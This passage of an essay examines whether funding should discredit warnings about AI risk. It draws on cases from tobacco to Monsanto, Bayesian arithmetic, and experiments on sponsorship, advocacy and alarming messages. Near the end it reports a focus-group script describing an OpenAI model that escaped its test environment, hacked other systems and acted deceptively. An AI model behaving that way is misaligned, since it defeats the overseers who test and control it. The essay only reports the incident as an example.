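The cases also cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of the message's quality. The tobacco companies hid what their scientists knew and told smokers something false. If the committee had paid for honest research and published it, people might remember the "Frank Statement" as decent corporate behaviour. Folta and the Sierra Club are more useful cases, since their main claims were sound and people attacked them anyway. Good evidence apparently doesn't protect a communicator from a funding scandal,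 though it may limit the damage to the cause. For example, the Sierra Club's funding from Aubrey McClendon did not make coal more popular with environmentalists.

The cases also do not show how much trust anyone lost, or for how long. Measuring that would take surveys of the same audience before and after the news, and pollsters do not know in advance when a scandal will break. The front-group experiments measured the immediate loss among students who had to read the exposure. For everyone else, the only evidence is angry blog posts and subscriber counts.

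### How closely AI safety funding matches

Cigarette makers funded the tobacco committee, and Coca-Cola funded the Global Energy Balance Network, to protect their products from regulation. The closest parallel in the AI debate is therefore Build American AI, and the comparison fits AI safety organisations poorly.

Any organization, though, could say one thing in public and another in private, as the tobacco companies did. ControlAI says publicly that it fears human extinction, so a leaked email expressing the same fear would not embarrass it. The Future of Life Institute's "Protect What's Human" campaign is more vulnerable to a leak. If staff had written in an internal memo that honest work and raising children test better than extinction, people who found the advertisements moving would be unhappy to read it. No such memo has appeared, and choosing a popular theme is far less serious than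 hiding evidence about cancer.

Folta's case is a closer match. CeSIA's plan to rely on the trust that creators have earned is the same strategy as Monsanto's "3rd-party approach", except that CeSIA has no product to sell. CeSIA explained its plan in a public funding proposal, whereas Lohuis described Monsanto's in an email he did not expect strangers to read. Folta, who has promoted biotechnology for years, already held his opinions before Monsanto's grant, so the grant cannot explain them. But a sponsor may well be the reason that a science channel that has rarely mentioned AI starts to cover it.

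The Sierra Club case is the best warning for organisations whose donors hold stakes in AI companies. McClendon's money funded a cause that many people supported for good reasons, but people became suspicious about the subject the Club avoided. The equivalent would be an AI safety organisation that criticises OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic. Outsiders can check for this without leaked documents by counting how often an organisation names each company and comparing what it asks of each.

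The Kurzgesagt case partly overlaps with AI risk communication, because the foundation that paid for the videos also funds much of AI safety. The case suggests that a popular channel can take millions from a billionaire's foundation, face a widely noticed accusation and keep its audience. But Kurzgesagt had a large income of its own and made hundreds of videos on other subjects. A new channel that depends on AI safety grants could not defend itself by saying that two-thirds of its money comes from viewers.

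The "truth" campaign had two advantages that no AI safety organisation has. Its money came from a legal settlement, so there was no donor whose motives anyone could question. By 1998 there was also no serious scientific dispute that smoking kills, whereas experts still disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Folta and the Sierra Club could at least tell a doubtful audience to ignore them and ask other scientists, but people who ask other scientists about a superintelligence warning will get several different answers.

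## Whether funding is a reason to reject a claim

A viewer who hears several different answers from scientists about superintelligence may fall back on the money. If donors paid for a warning, she can dismiss it without judging what it says. Kevin Folta's opponents treated his defence of modified crops that way, and some opponents of AI regulation do the same with warnings about extinction. Written out in full, the argument runs:

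1. Somebody paid the speaker.
2. Payment changes what people say.
3. So the speaker's statement is weak evidence.
4. So the claim is false or exaggerated.

Whether somebody paid for a video is a question of fact, though critics can use the word "paid" too broadly. A fee for one video is a payment for that video. But a research grant the presenter held six years ago, from a foundation that also supports AI safety, probably did not influence this week's script.

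To show that payment changed what a speaker said, a critic has to compare it with what the speaker would have said without the payment. In Cain's coin-jar experiments, incentives biased advice on average, which justifies some suspicion of a paid stranger. But audiences often know more about a speaker, such as what he or she said before being paid. Folta, for instance, had promoted biotechnology for years before Monsanto's grant.

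Even if the money changed what a video creator said, her claim is weak evidence only if she would probably have made it whether or not it was true. A sponsor that pays the same fee for any honest conclusion gives her no reason to do that. Payment also weakens only the claims that rest on her word. If she describes an experiment that viewers can look up, the result is as strong as evidence as it would be in an unpaid video, although the sponsor may have helped choose it.

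Weak evidence for a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. An estate agent on commission will call a house dry whether or not it is, so her assurance gives a buyer almost no reason to believe either that it is dry or that it is damp.

### What a paid warning is worth

Some invented numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 30% chance that AI poses a serious risk. An unpaid expert would warn the public with probability 0.6 if the risk is real and 0.2 if it is not. After hearing the warning, the viewer should believe in the risk with probability

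(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 56%

A paid speaker would warn with probability 0.9 if the risk is real and 0.8 if it is not. The same calculation gives

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 33%

The unpaid expert is three times as likely to warn when the risk is real as when it isn't, while the paid speaker is only 1.125 times as likely. Payment removes nearly all of the warning's value as evidence but doesn't turn it into evidence against the risk, so the viewer becomes slightly more confident that the risk is real.

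A paid warning should lower a listener's 30% estimate of the risk only if the speaker is more likely to give it when there is no risk than when there is one. This could happen if donors hired presenters only when independent experts refused to speak, because the hiring would then be a sign that the experts were unconvinced. A critic making this argument about AI would have to show that unpaid experts have been unusually quiet, but Geoffrey Hinton, for one, has warned about the risk publicly.

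The mistake is tempting when people learn about the funding after they hear the warning. Suppose a viewer takes the presenter for an unpaid expert, and her confidence in the warning rises to 56%. When a newspaper reveals the sponsor a month later, it should drop to 33%. This 23-point fall only removes the confidence she gained by thinking the presenter was unpaid, though it feels like a refutation. If her confidence drops to 10%, she has treated the payment as evidence that AI is safe.

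It is easier to defend calling a paid claim exaggerated than calling it false. Suppose a presenter puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and a viewer has reason to think the fee added five percentage points. She should then treat the figure as she would a 15% estimate from an unpaid presenter. If her own estimate had been 5%, the paid presenter's claim should still raise it.

Hiring more speakers raises belief less than a sponsor might hope. Ten paid speakers who each judged the matter independently would together raise belief from 30% to about 58%, roughly as much as one unpaid expert would. If all ten worked from the same briefing, they would count as one speaker, and belief would rise only to about 33%.

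A paid speaker provides much more information when she doesn't say what the sponsor wants. On these numbers, if she doesn't warn, belief falls to about 18%, exactly as it would if an unpaid expert didn't warn.

### When funders pick people who already agree

Sponsors and creators often answer the charge of bias by saying that the creator held the same views before anyone paid her. If so, the payment hasn't changed what she says or made it less sincere. But her statement can still mislead an audience that doesn't know how the sponsor chose her.

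Suppose that in a large field of experts, 60% would warn of a risk if it is real and 20% if it is not. A funder finds ten who already want to warn and pays for their cameras, editors and advertising. All ten say only what they believe. But the funder could have found ten such experts whether or not the risk is real, so a viewer who knows how they were chosen learns nothing about the risk from seeing them. If she thought it was 30% likely to be real before, she should still think so.

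A listener would learn a lot from ten experts picked at random. If they had reached their views independently, her belief should rise to about 95% if six of them warned, and fall below 2% if only two did. Choosing which experts she hears can therefore destroy more evidence than a fee that changes what experts say, even when everyone involved in the choice is honest.

The viewer doesn't know how many experts declined to speak, but the funder has that number in its email records. To find ten willing speakers, the funder would have to approach about 17 experts on average if the risk is real and about 50 if it is not.

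Even a survey of the whole field could be influenced by funding, because money can affect who is in the field. Such a survey would count both AI safety researchers and the people building AI as experts. Donors have paid for research posts and fellowships in AI safety for years, and people who are already worried are more likely to apply. AI companies pay many more people to build the technology, and someone who thinks it will probably kill everyone is less likely to take that job.

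### How people respond to attacks on motives

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, tested how people react when someone attacks a scientist instead of the science. In two experiments, the first with 439 college students and the second with 199 American adults, participants read claims on subjects that the researchers had invented or that few people would know. In one claim, a Dr. Martinez reported that a chemical in Gold Bond foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers.

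Participants saw six of the twelve test claims alone and the other six each followed by a sentence of criticism. For the foot powder claim, the criticism might be that Martinez's study had no control group, or that he had been a paid consultant to the manufacturer for more than eight years. Participants then rated the claim, not the scientist, on a six-point scale.

| Criticism | Loss of support, students | Loss of support, adults |
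|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the study | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Faked data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Faked data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Degree from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Reputation for sloppy work | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The conflict of interest did about as much damage as a flaw in the study or outright fraud, and the differences between these criticisms were not statistically reliable. The two attacks on competence had no reliable effect. Barnes and colleagues had predicted that attacks on the data would do the most harm.

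The participants were not necessarily irrational. As Barnes and colleagues point out, an attack on a person is a fallacy only when it is irrelevant to the claim, and a conflict of interest may well be relevant. Their indifference to sloppy work is harder to defend, since a careless researcher's finding is also weak evidence.

The experiments can't show for certain whether people only discounted the claims or also rejected them, because everyone who rated a claim had first heard that a scientist made it. The ratings for one claim suggest that people mostly discounted it. Without criticism, its average rating was 3.03, on a scale from 1 (strongly in favour) to 6 (strongly opposed). The typical loss of support from a conflict of interest would move that to between 3.6 and 3.9, just past the midpoint of 3.5. People seem to have disregarded the scientist's evidence and perhaps leaned slightly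 against the claim.

These results are convenient for anyone who wants to discredit a warning, because mentioning a payment takes one sentence and no knowledge of the subject. Accusing a scientist of faking a study's data did no more harm than pointing out a flaw in the study, so an opponent who has already mentioned the payment may gain little by also answering the argument. The method also works against sound claims. Barnes and colleagues cite a finding that 91% of anti-vaccine websites say conflicts of interest are rife in medicine.

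In practice the effect is probably smaller. The participants had never heard of these scientists, the scientists had no chance to reply, and the criticism came directly after the claim. The Dutch psychiatrists who read a funding line at the bottom of an abstract hardly reacted to it.

### A warning about a chatbot

An attack on a speaker's politics may work differently from an attack on her income. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each discussed one of these beliefs with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers had told ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making up evidence.

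Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no message, and a quarter read a general notice that AI systems can be biased. Another quarter read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The rest read the same warning, along with facts about Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party.

Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 with no message and by 0.86 points with the strongest warning, a 28% reduction in persuasion (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The warning without Altman cut persuasion by 23%, and the general notice made no detectable difference. The strongest warning also lowered the share of people who dropped the belief altogether, from 34% with no message to 22%.

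Participants who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, and there was little sign that they had stopped listening. Their views still shifted most of the distance that unwarned participants' views did. This is closer to discounting a claim than to rejecting it, although in this case even discounting left them further from what economists believe than unwarned participants were.

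The statements about Altman were all true. Republicans read that he had given $200,000 to help re-elect President Biden, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to President Trump's inaugural fund. The researchers could make him look like an opponent of either party by choosing facts from his record, much as a funder can choose ten sincere experts.

The 28% is a poor guide to what would happen to a human presenter. Most participants in the group with no message had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics, but followers have watched a creator for years and may defend her, or feel betrayed. ChatGPT could also answer each objection as it came up, whereas a video leaves a warned viewer's objections unanswered. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested one short conversation with one company's chatbot, and their warnings were about partisan bias, not financial bias.

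Even so, the message "this source may be biased" had no effect, while "this source is biased against your side" had a large effect. If that holds for people, critics of AI safety organisations would be more effective if they called them left-wing than if they said they were paid.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

The best-known argument from funding in this debate is David Sacks's claim that a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex" manufactured public distrust of AI. As evidence that the money worked, Sacks cited polls, reported by Roytburg, in which 83% of respondents in China thought that AI's benefits outweigh its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. He blamed "propaganda money" for the gap, but the two countries differ in many ways besides donations to AI safety, including what their newspapers may print.

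Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, answered in November 2025 that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which the donors don't talk about. This was a good reply at the time, and the Seismic Foundation's research supports it. It is weaker now because 63% of Americans in a Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity (cited in Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*).

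Paid videos still probably don't explain most of the public's growing attention to AI. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew 173 million views, and nobody has shown that a donor paid him to resign. Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei also gave loud warnings. Polling by Blue Rose Research suggested that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than it had in the previous year.

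A better version of the charge is that the sources are not independent. According to Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), companies commission safety evaluations, nonprofits interpret the alarming results, subsidised journalists report them, and the resulting fear gives evaluators more power. Some investors in the AI companies also support the organisations that assess them. A newspaper reader might count an evaluator, a campaigner and a reporter as three separate sources when one donor supports all three. She should then give them less weight than three unconnected sources, as with the creators who worked from one briefing.

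Agreement among groups that share a funder is stronger evidence if they reached their conclusions separately, which is difficult to establish from a list of grants. Nirit Weiss-Blatt's map of the field contains hundreds of organisations, and Adelstein says that they share a vocabulary but do not necessarily coordinate. Techdirt's *2024* puts the money from effective altruism at $1.6 billion, but the size of the total does not show whether the groups worked independently. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleges a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Planning alone is a weak accusation, since every campaign plans, and ControlAI publishes its aims. Evidence that supposedly separate groups had agreed on their findings beforehand would be far more serious.

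OpenAI has tried to establish the facts in court. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* reports that the company sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to nonprofits, including Encode. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said OpenAI found it suspicious that several organisations opposed its restructuring after Elon Musk sued the company. Documents could show whether Musk paid anyone, but the demand also burdens a small nonprofit. Even if Musk had paid for Encode's entire brief supporting his case, the judge would still have to decide whether its legal arguments were right.

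Trump officials have since shifted from criticizing the donors' money to criticizing their identity. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric". Forlini adds that about 70% of its members lean left, according to a 2024 survey, which makes it an easy target. The chatbot experiment suggests that attacks on the donors' identity will persuade Republicans more than a list of grants would, but these attacks are even less relevant to whether AI is dangerous.

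### The charge that extinction talk serves AI companies

Other critics think the industry itself benefits from the fear. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies to cigarette companies, which answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives draw attention to a future catastrophe so that discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms look small.

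Kayser-Bril's best evidence is about timing. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed one. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the industry's warning about extinction and seconds later praised American companies' voluntary rules. A few months later she pushed to weaken the Act. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives secretly coordinated, and thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked.

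The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* makes a similar case about Amodei, who published a long essay on AI's dangers in January 2026, seventeen days before Anthropic raised $30 billion. Investors had presumably begun negotiating a deal of that size before they read the essay.

If warnings help to sell AI, an executive would give them whether or not they were true, and a listener should learn as little from him as from the paid speaker. But they may not help. Kayser-Bril observes that even the nuclear industry never used warnings to sell its product and always played down the risk of disaster. He takes this as a sign of how unusual the tactic is. It could equally mean that companies normally lose by calling their product deadly, in which case the warning is an admission against the company's interest. Suppose an executive would warn with probability 0.3 if the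 risk is real and 0.05 if it is not. His warning should then raise a listener's belief in the risk from 30% to 72%, while the paid speaker's should raise it only to 33%.

Whether a company's funding is a reason to reject a speaker's warning about AI probably depends on what the speaker asks for. A warning that calls only for voluntary rules costs the company almost nothing, while support for a law that would stop its main project could cost it billions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, applies much the same standard to his own side. According to an article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, he said that AI safety advocates are not trying to help the companies, but that many risk being "too cozy" with them and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them.

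Sacks thinks donors spread the fear of extinction to bring about regulation, while Kayser-Bril thinks companies spread it to avoid regulation. Both could be right about different speakers, but neither theory of who benefits shows that the claim of extinction risk is false.

To show that the danger is exaggerated, a critic has to examine the reasoning. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) does this. It objects that mathematical language about the far future hides how little anyone knows. It adds that a focus on humanity's survival looks neutral while it draws attention away from immediate harms that are harder to count. Both objections would stand if nobody had ever received a grant. (The first applies to the invented 30% as well.)

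### Who spread the attacks

AI safety organisations and their allies also look into who funds their opponents. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X from the weeks around Coxon's resignation. He sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", and criticising METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Each of these surged straight after the resignation.

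Johnston concludes that accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups produced and amplified much of the backlash. The accounts include Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. He argues that the accusation of a coordinated, well-funded campaign applies to the accusers as well as their targets. He also concedes that many well-funded groups do promote warnings about AI and deserve scepticism, and that some of the loudest critics have no known links to the industry.

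The evidence for coordination is only moderate. Critics who had never spoken to each other would also have posted more in the week of a widely discussed resignation. Ties to the industry don't show that anyone was paid, and people who invest in AI may attack its opponents without being told to. The later investigation by Model Republic, which Johnston's organisation publishes, offers stronger evidence because the articles that influencers were probably paid to share included attacks on "AI doomers".

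The AI-generated "journalists" that attack the industry's critics are an extreme case. Johnston's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* reports that one of them, "Michael Chen", emailed Nathan Calvin of Encode for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. A bot set up to attack critics will do so whatever the facts are, so its articles are worthless as testimony, but a document quoted in one of them could still be genuine.

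The same test applies to Sacks. He is a technology investor, and Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reports that he gave his blessing to Innovation Council Action, which planned to spend more than $100 million on Republicans in the midterms. He would probably call the danger overblown whether or not it was, so his claim is weak evidence that AI is safe, but it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous. Johnston's organisation exists to criticise AI companies, so readers should also discount his opinion of the companies' motives and look at the posts he collected.

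Comparing the two sides' budgets does not help to judge their claims either, because campaign accounts contain no information about what AI can do. When Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, a person who distrusted the richer side would have distrusted the industry. By October 2026, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the group had received no new donations in the previous quarter. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) counts $27.9 million of election spending by the industry's super PACs up to early November and $44.4 million by super PACs that want AI safeguards or oppose the industry on populist grounds. The same person would now have to distrust the warnings about AI.

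## The separate effects of advocacy and alarming claims

Someone who dislikes a sponsored video about AI risk may mention the money first, even though she may have been put off by the video's request to support a law or its claim that AI could kill everyone. She might have disliked an unpaid video that did either. If she finds the claim absurd, a clearer sponsorship label won't regain her trust, nor will softening the claim help if she objects to the payment.

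### What a hostile reaction can't tell a sponsor

In an invented example, viewers give an ordinary science video 6.0 out of 8 for credibility, and give 5.0 to a sponsored episode that warns of extinction and asks them to write to a lawmaker. The payment could account for 0.8 of the one-point drop, and the request and the warning for 0.1 each. Or the warning could account for 0.8 and the payment for almost nothing. The ratings fit both explanations equally well because the episode combined the payment, the request and the warning.

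Researchers could separate the effects of payment, advocacy and alarming claims by making eight versions of one episode, which would be paid or unpaid, include an advocacy request or not, and make a mild or an alarming claim. They would randomly assign each viewer to one version, then compare responses to the four paid versions with responses to the four unpaid ones, and do the same for the request and the claim. Because every viewer counts towards all three comparisons, about 440 people in total would be enough to detect an effect as large as the average credibility loss from a sponsorship label.

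Payment and alarming claims may also have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. For example, a fee alone might lower trust by 0.1 points and an alarming claim alone by 0.2, but the two together by 0.9, because viewers forgive a fee only when the claim is modest. Separate studies of payment and alarm would miss the extra 0.6. Detecting a combined effect takes about four times as many people as detecting a single effect of the same size, or about 1,760 here. Nobody seems to have run an experiment on AI risk that tests for a combined effect.

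Angry comments are poor evidence of the separate effects of advocacy and alarming claims. Few critics offer even the limited comparison made by the essayist at fromjason.xyz, who criticized an unsponsored interview as harshly as sponsored material.

An alarming claim can also make people suspect a financial motive. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people took this for either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing before the company's share sale. The suspicion had some basis because Hubinger works for Anthropic, but his post was not an advertisement and did not obviously benefit the company. Viewers who complain about a sponsor may likewise have looked for one because the claim sounded extreme.

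### Scientists who recommend policies

The best experiments on advocacy concern scientists, many of whom fear that recommending a policy will make the public trust them less. John Kotcher of George Mason University and his colleagues tested this in a 2017 study. IFLScience reports that 1,235 people took part online. They read a biography of Dr Dave Wilson, an invented expert, which described him as either a climate scientist or the chief meteorologist at a local television station. They then read posts by Wilson about an interview he had given, and rated his credibility and motives.

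One of the six posts only reported that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had reached 400 parts per million, while others called for action in general or for a particular policy. Wilson's credibility held up in five of the six cases and fell when he recommended building more nuclear power plants, according to the publisher's release, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017). It did not fall when he called for limits on coal plants, as dana1981 (2017) points out in *Scientists can be advocates and maintain scientific credibility*. Limiting coal plants is just as specific a policy as building nuclear ones, so people probably objected to nuclear power rather than to a scientist advocating a policy. Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on the study, welcomed the result but warned colleagues not to take it as "a green light" to say anything they liked.

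In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) extended the test to other subjects. Four of the five researchers had worked on Kotcher's study, so this is not an independent check. They showed 2,453 American adults an extract from a newspaper article by the same Dr Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. A third of the versions only described the danger, a third added a mild proposal, and a third added a controversial one. Participants rated Wilson from 1 to 8 on nine qualities, including expertise, honesty and concern for society. A separate group of 202 people had rated how controversial each proposal was, from 1 to 5.

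| Wilson's proposal | Controversy | Change in credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory yearly flu shots | 4.10 | −0.38 |
| A binding climate measure | 3.82 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Limits on medical marijuana | 3.50 | +0.17 (not significant) |
| Limits on coastal building | 3.17 | +0.26 |
| Tax rebates for solar panels | 2.43 | +0.29 |
| Warning labels on marijuana | 2.25 | −0.05 (not significant) |
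| Severe weather alerts | 1.83 | +0.28 |
| Signs about hand washing | 1.81 | +0.22 (not significant) |

Wilson lost credibility only when he advocated compulsory flu shots, and three other proposals made him more credible than when he only described the danger. The loss from the flu shots was about 0.27 standard deviations, almost exactly the average loss from a sponsorship label in Eisend's pooled studies, so advocating an unpopular policy can evidently harm credibility as much as sponsorship does.

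Beall and colleagues think the topic and the particular proposal mattered more than how controversial it was. Yet among the four controversial proposals, Wilson's credibility fell steadily as controversy rose, though four cases are too few to prove a rule. Their other explanation, that a flu mandate applies to everyone's body while few people own coastal land, is also plausible. In this respect, a ban on superintelligence would resemble the building limits because it would restrict a handful of companies, while a law that made viewers give up their chatbots would be closer to the flu mandate.

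Participants noticed that Wilson was trying to persuade them whenever he proposed anything, but those who noticed it more did not find him less credible, and for flu and climate change they found him slightly more credible. People trusted him less when they thought he wanted to promote himself, and more when they thought he wanted to serve the public. In the studies of sponsored content, by contrast, understanding the intent to persuade was associated with lower credibility. Audiences may mind that advertisers persuade people for their own benefit. If so, a fee could reduce trust in a creator by making her advocacy look like a job, even among viewers who would have welcomed the same advice from her unpaid. Beall and colleagues measured motives and credibility in the same survey, so they can't prove that one caused the other, and no version of Wilson had a sponsor.

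Experts may worry more about how their colleagues see them than about how the public does. Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, interviewed 47 climate experts in the United States and Britain. Some feared that other scientists would suspect them of bending their research to suit a cause, and one said that an activist had "lost something in terms of the objectivity". Others thought that warning the public was part of their duty. An AI researcher who appears in a campaign video could similarly lose standing with colleagues, even if every viewer liked her.

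### Campaigns that set out to persuade

Campaigners start with less goodwill than scientists. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) ran the same experiment in Britain and the United States in February and March 2026, with 1,800 people in each country. Participants named a political issue that mattered to them and imagined that a campaign on the opposite side had contacted them. In the informational version, the campaigner shared facts, answered questions and let participants make up their own minds. In the persuasive version, the campaigner tried to change their opinion with "persuasion techniques" and adapted the arguments to what they said.

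This experiment measured trust in the organisation, which most research on messages does not do. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether an organisation using this approach was untrustworthy, deserved support, should be held accountable, and harmed its own cause. Open persuasion worsened the average judgment by 0.38 points in the United States and 0.40 in Britain, or roughly 0.3 standard deviations. It also made people feel about 0.8 points more pressured.

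However, it had little effect on their willingness to take part. Willingness to talk to the campaigner fell by 0.23 points in Britain and by a statistically insignificant 0.18 in the United States. An organisation that counts only responses, as ControlAI does with messages to lawmakers, could therefore miss a loss of trust among the people it contacts.

The penalty for a sponsored video is probably smaller. All the participants heard from opponents about an issue they cared about deeply, whereas most viewers of a science channel have no firm position on superintelligence. Campaigners also don't usually announce that they are about to use persuasion techniques. The participants imagined a conversation, with no mention of a sponsor.

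Half of the participants imagined an AI chatbot in place of the human campaigner, and this hurt the organisation's reputation more than persuasion did, by about half a point. The damage was greatest among people who already thought AI was risky, so an AI safety organisation that automated its outreach would annoy the people most likely to agree with it.

Wilson's readers accepted his attempts to persuade them, but the campaigner's audience did not. An earlier experiment by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney, which Beall and colleagues describe, may explain part of the difference. Participants led to expect information from climate scientists trusted a persuasive message less, while those who expected persuasion trusted it more. People seem to dislike getting something other than what they expected. That is a problem for an episode of SciShow, whose viewers come for an explanation and find an appeal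 to lawmakers at the end. The same appeal would not surprise viewers of ControlAI's own channel, but very few people would see it there.

### Whether extinction moves people to act

Alarming claims differ from advocacy because a presenter can describe a terrifying danger without recommending anything. Most tests of alarming messages about AI were designed to find out what makes people act, because campaigners wanted to know.

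In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation, working with the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Jobs did best overall, children also did well, and existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked only fourth even among 18- to 24-year-olds, the age group that liked it most.

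A test of this kind ranks messages against each other and can't show whether any of them works alone. If five themes would each move 50 people in 100 and extinction would move 40, extinction would still rank last. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction ranked low because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. These explanations are reasonable and draw on other research, but the ranking doesn't test them.

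A British trial in March 2026 gave a similar result for extinction. The research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones*, an essay by a technology founder new to the field, gives the scores on an index out of 100 as 100 for environmental harms, 58 for job losses, 38 for damage to relationships and 14 for human extinction. The score of 100 suggests that the index is relative to the strongest harm and that the scores are not percentages of people. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people get angry more easily about a data centre's water use than about a machine that does not exist yet.

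The lab lists the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent funders on Manifund. A critic could suspect that this funding influenced the result, given which harm came first. But the lab had registered its plan in advance, which limits how far anyone could adjust the result, and extinction also came last in an American test with different funders.

Neither team measured trust in a sponsor or a speaker. Someone may decline to sign a petition because she doesn't believe the warning, or because she believes it and feels helpless. Other evidence suggests that disbelief is not the main obstacle. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also asked their participants about four risks from AI, and in both countries people agreed more strongly that unchecked AI could threaten humanity's existence than that it would cause widespread unemployment. The British participants answered only weeks before extinction ranked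 last in the British trial.

Alarming messages do make people more worried. In experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe, according to the essay on votes and money. The University of Zurich emphasises that their concern about present harms did not fall, which answers a common complaint about such warnings. In another experiment, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read short stories about dangers such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots and chemical weapons. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that every story raised concern, and recommends vivid stories, ideally about one identifiable victim. Extinction has no single victim, which may be another reason it moves people less.

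Whether people believe a warning also depends on the evidence that comes with it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups the research firm held with conservative and liberal Americans in July and August 2026. In the first round, a script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced their warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Participants, most of whom had not heard of the incident, stopped treating catastrophic risk as scaremongering.

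The second script also differed in other ways, such as including an admission that the subject sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not fully explain the better response. Focus groups are also small, and Engagious does not say who paid for these. Still, people believed the claim more readily in the second round even though it was just as frightening in both, which suggests that an audience that rejects a warning as extreme may be objecting to a lack of evidence.

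Participants in the first round also supported all six proposed safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A sponsor that wants a law may therefore not need to make alarming claims, though one that thinks people should know about the danger can hardly avoid them.

### An evening at Harvard

Some audiences respond strongly to talk of extinction. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, after which the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares (2026) report anonymous surveys from before and after the event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

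The surveys asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The 20-point rise in the median overstates the change. People chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and each median is the midpoint of a range, so a few changed answers could move it by 20 points. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer twice.

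Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The experts may have learned more from Kestin's counterarguments than from a case they already knew, though two people are very weak evidence for this.

The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title, and half of them gave estimates of around 50% or more before it began. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, although their question did not ask them to assume that nobody would restrain the companies. Some people may also have given a higher number after the talk out of politeness. Soares, who gave the talk, was also one of the two researchers who measured its effect.

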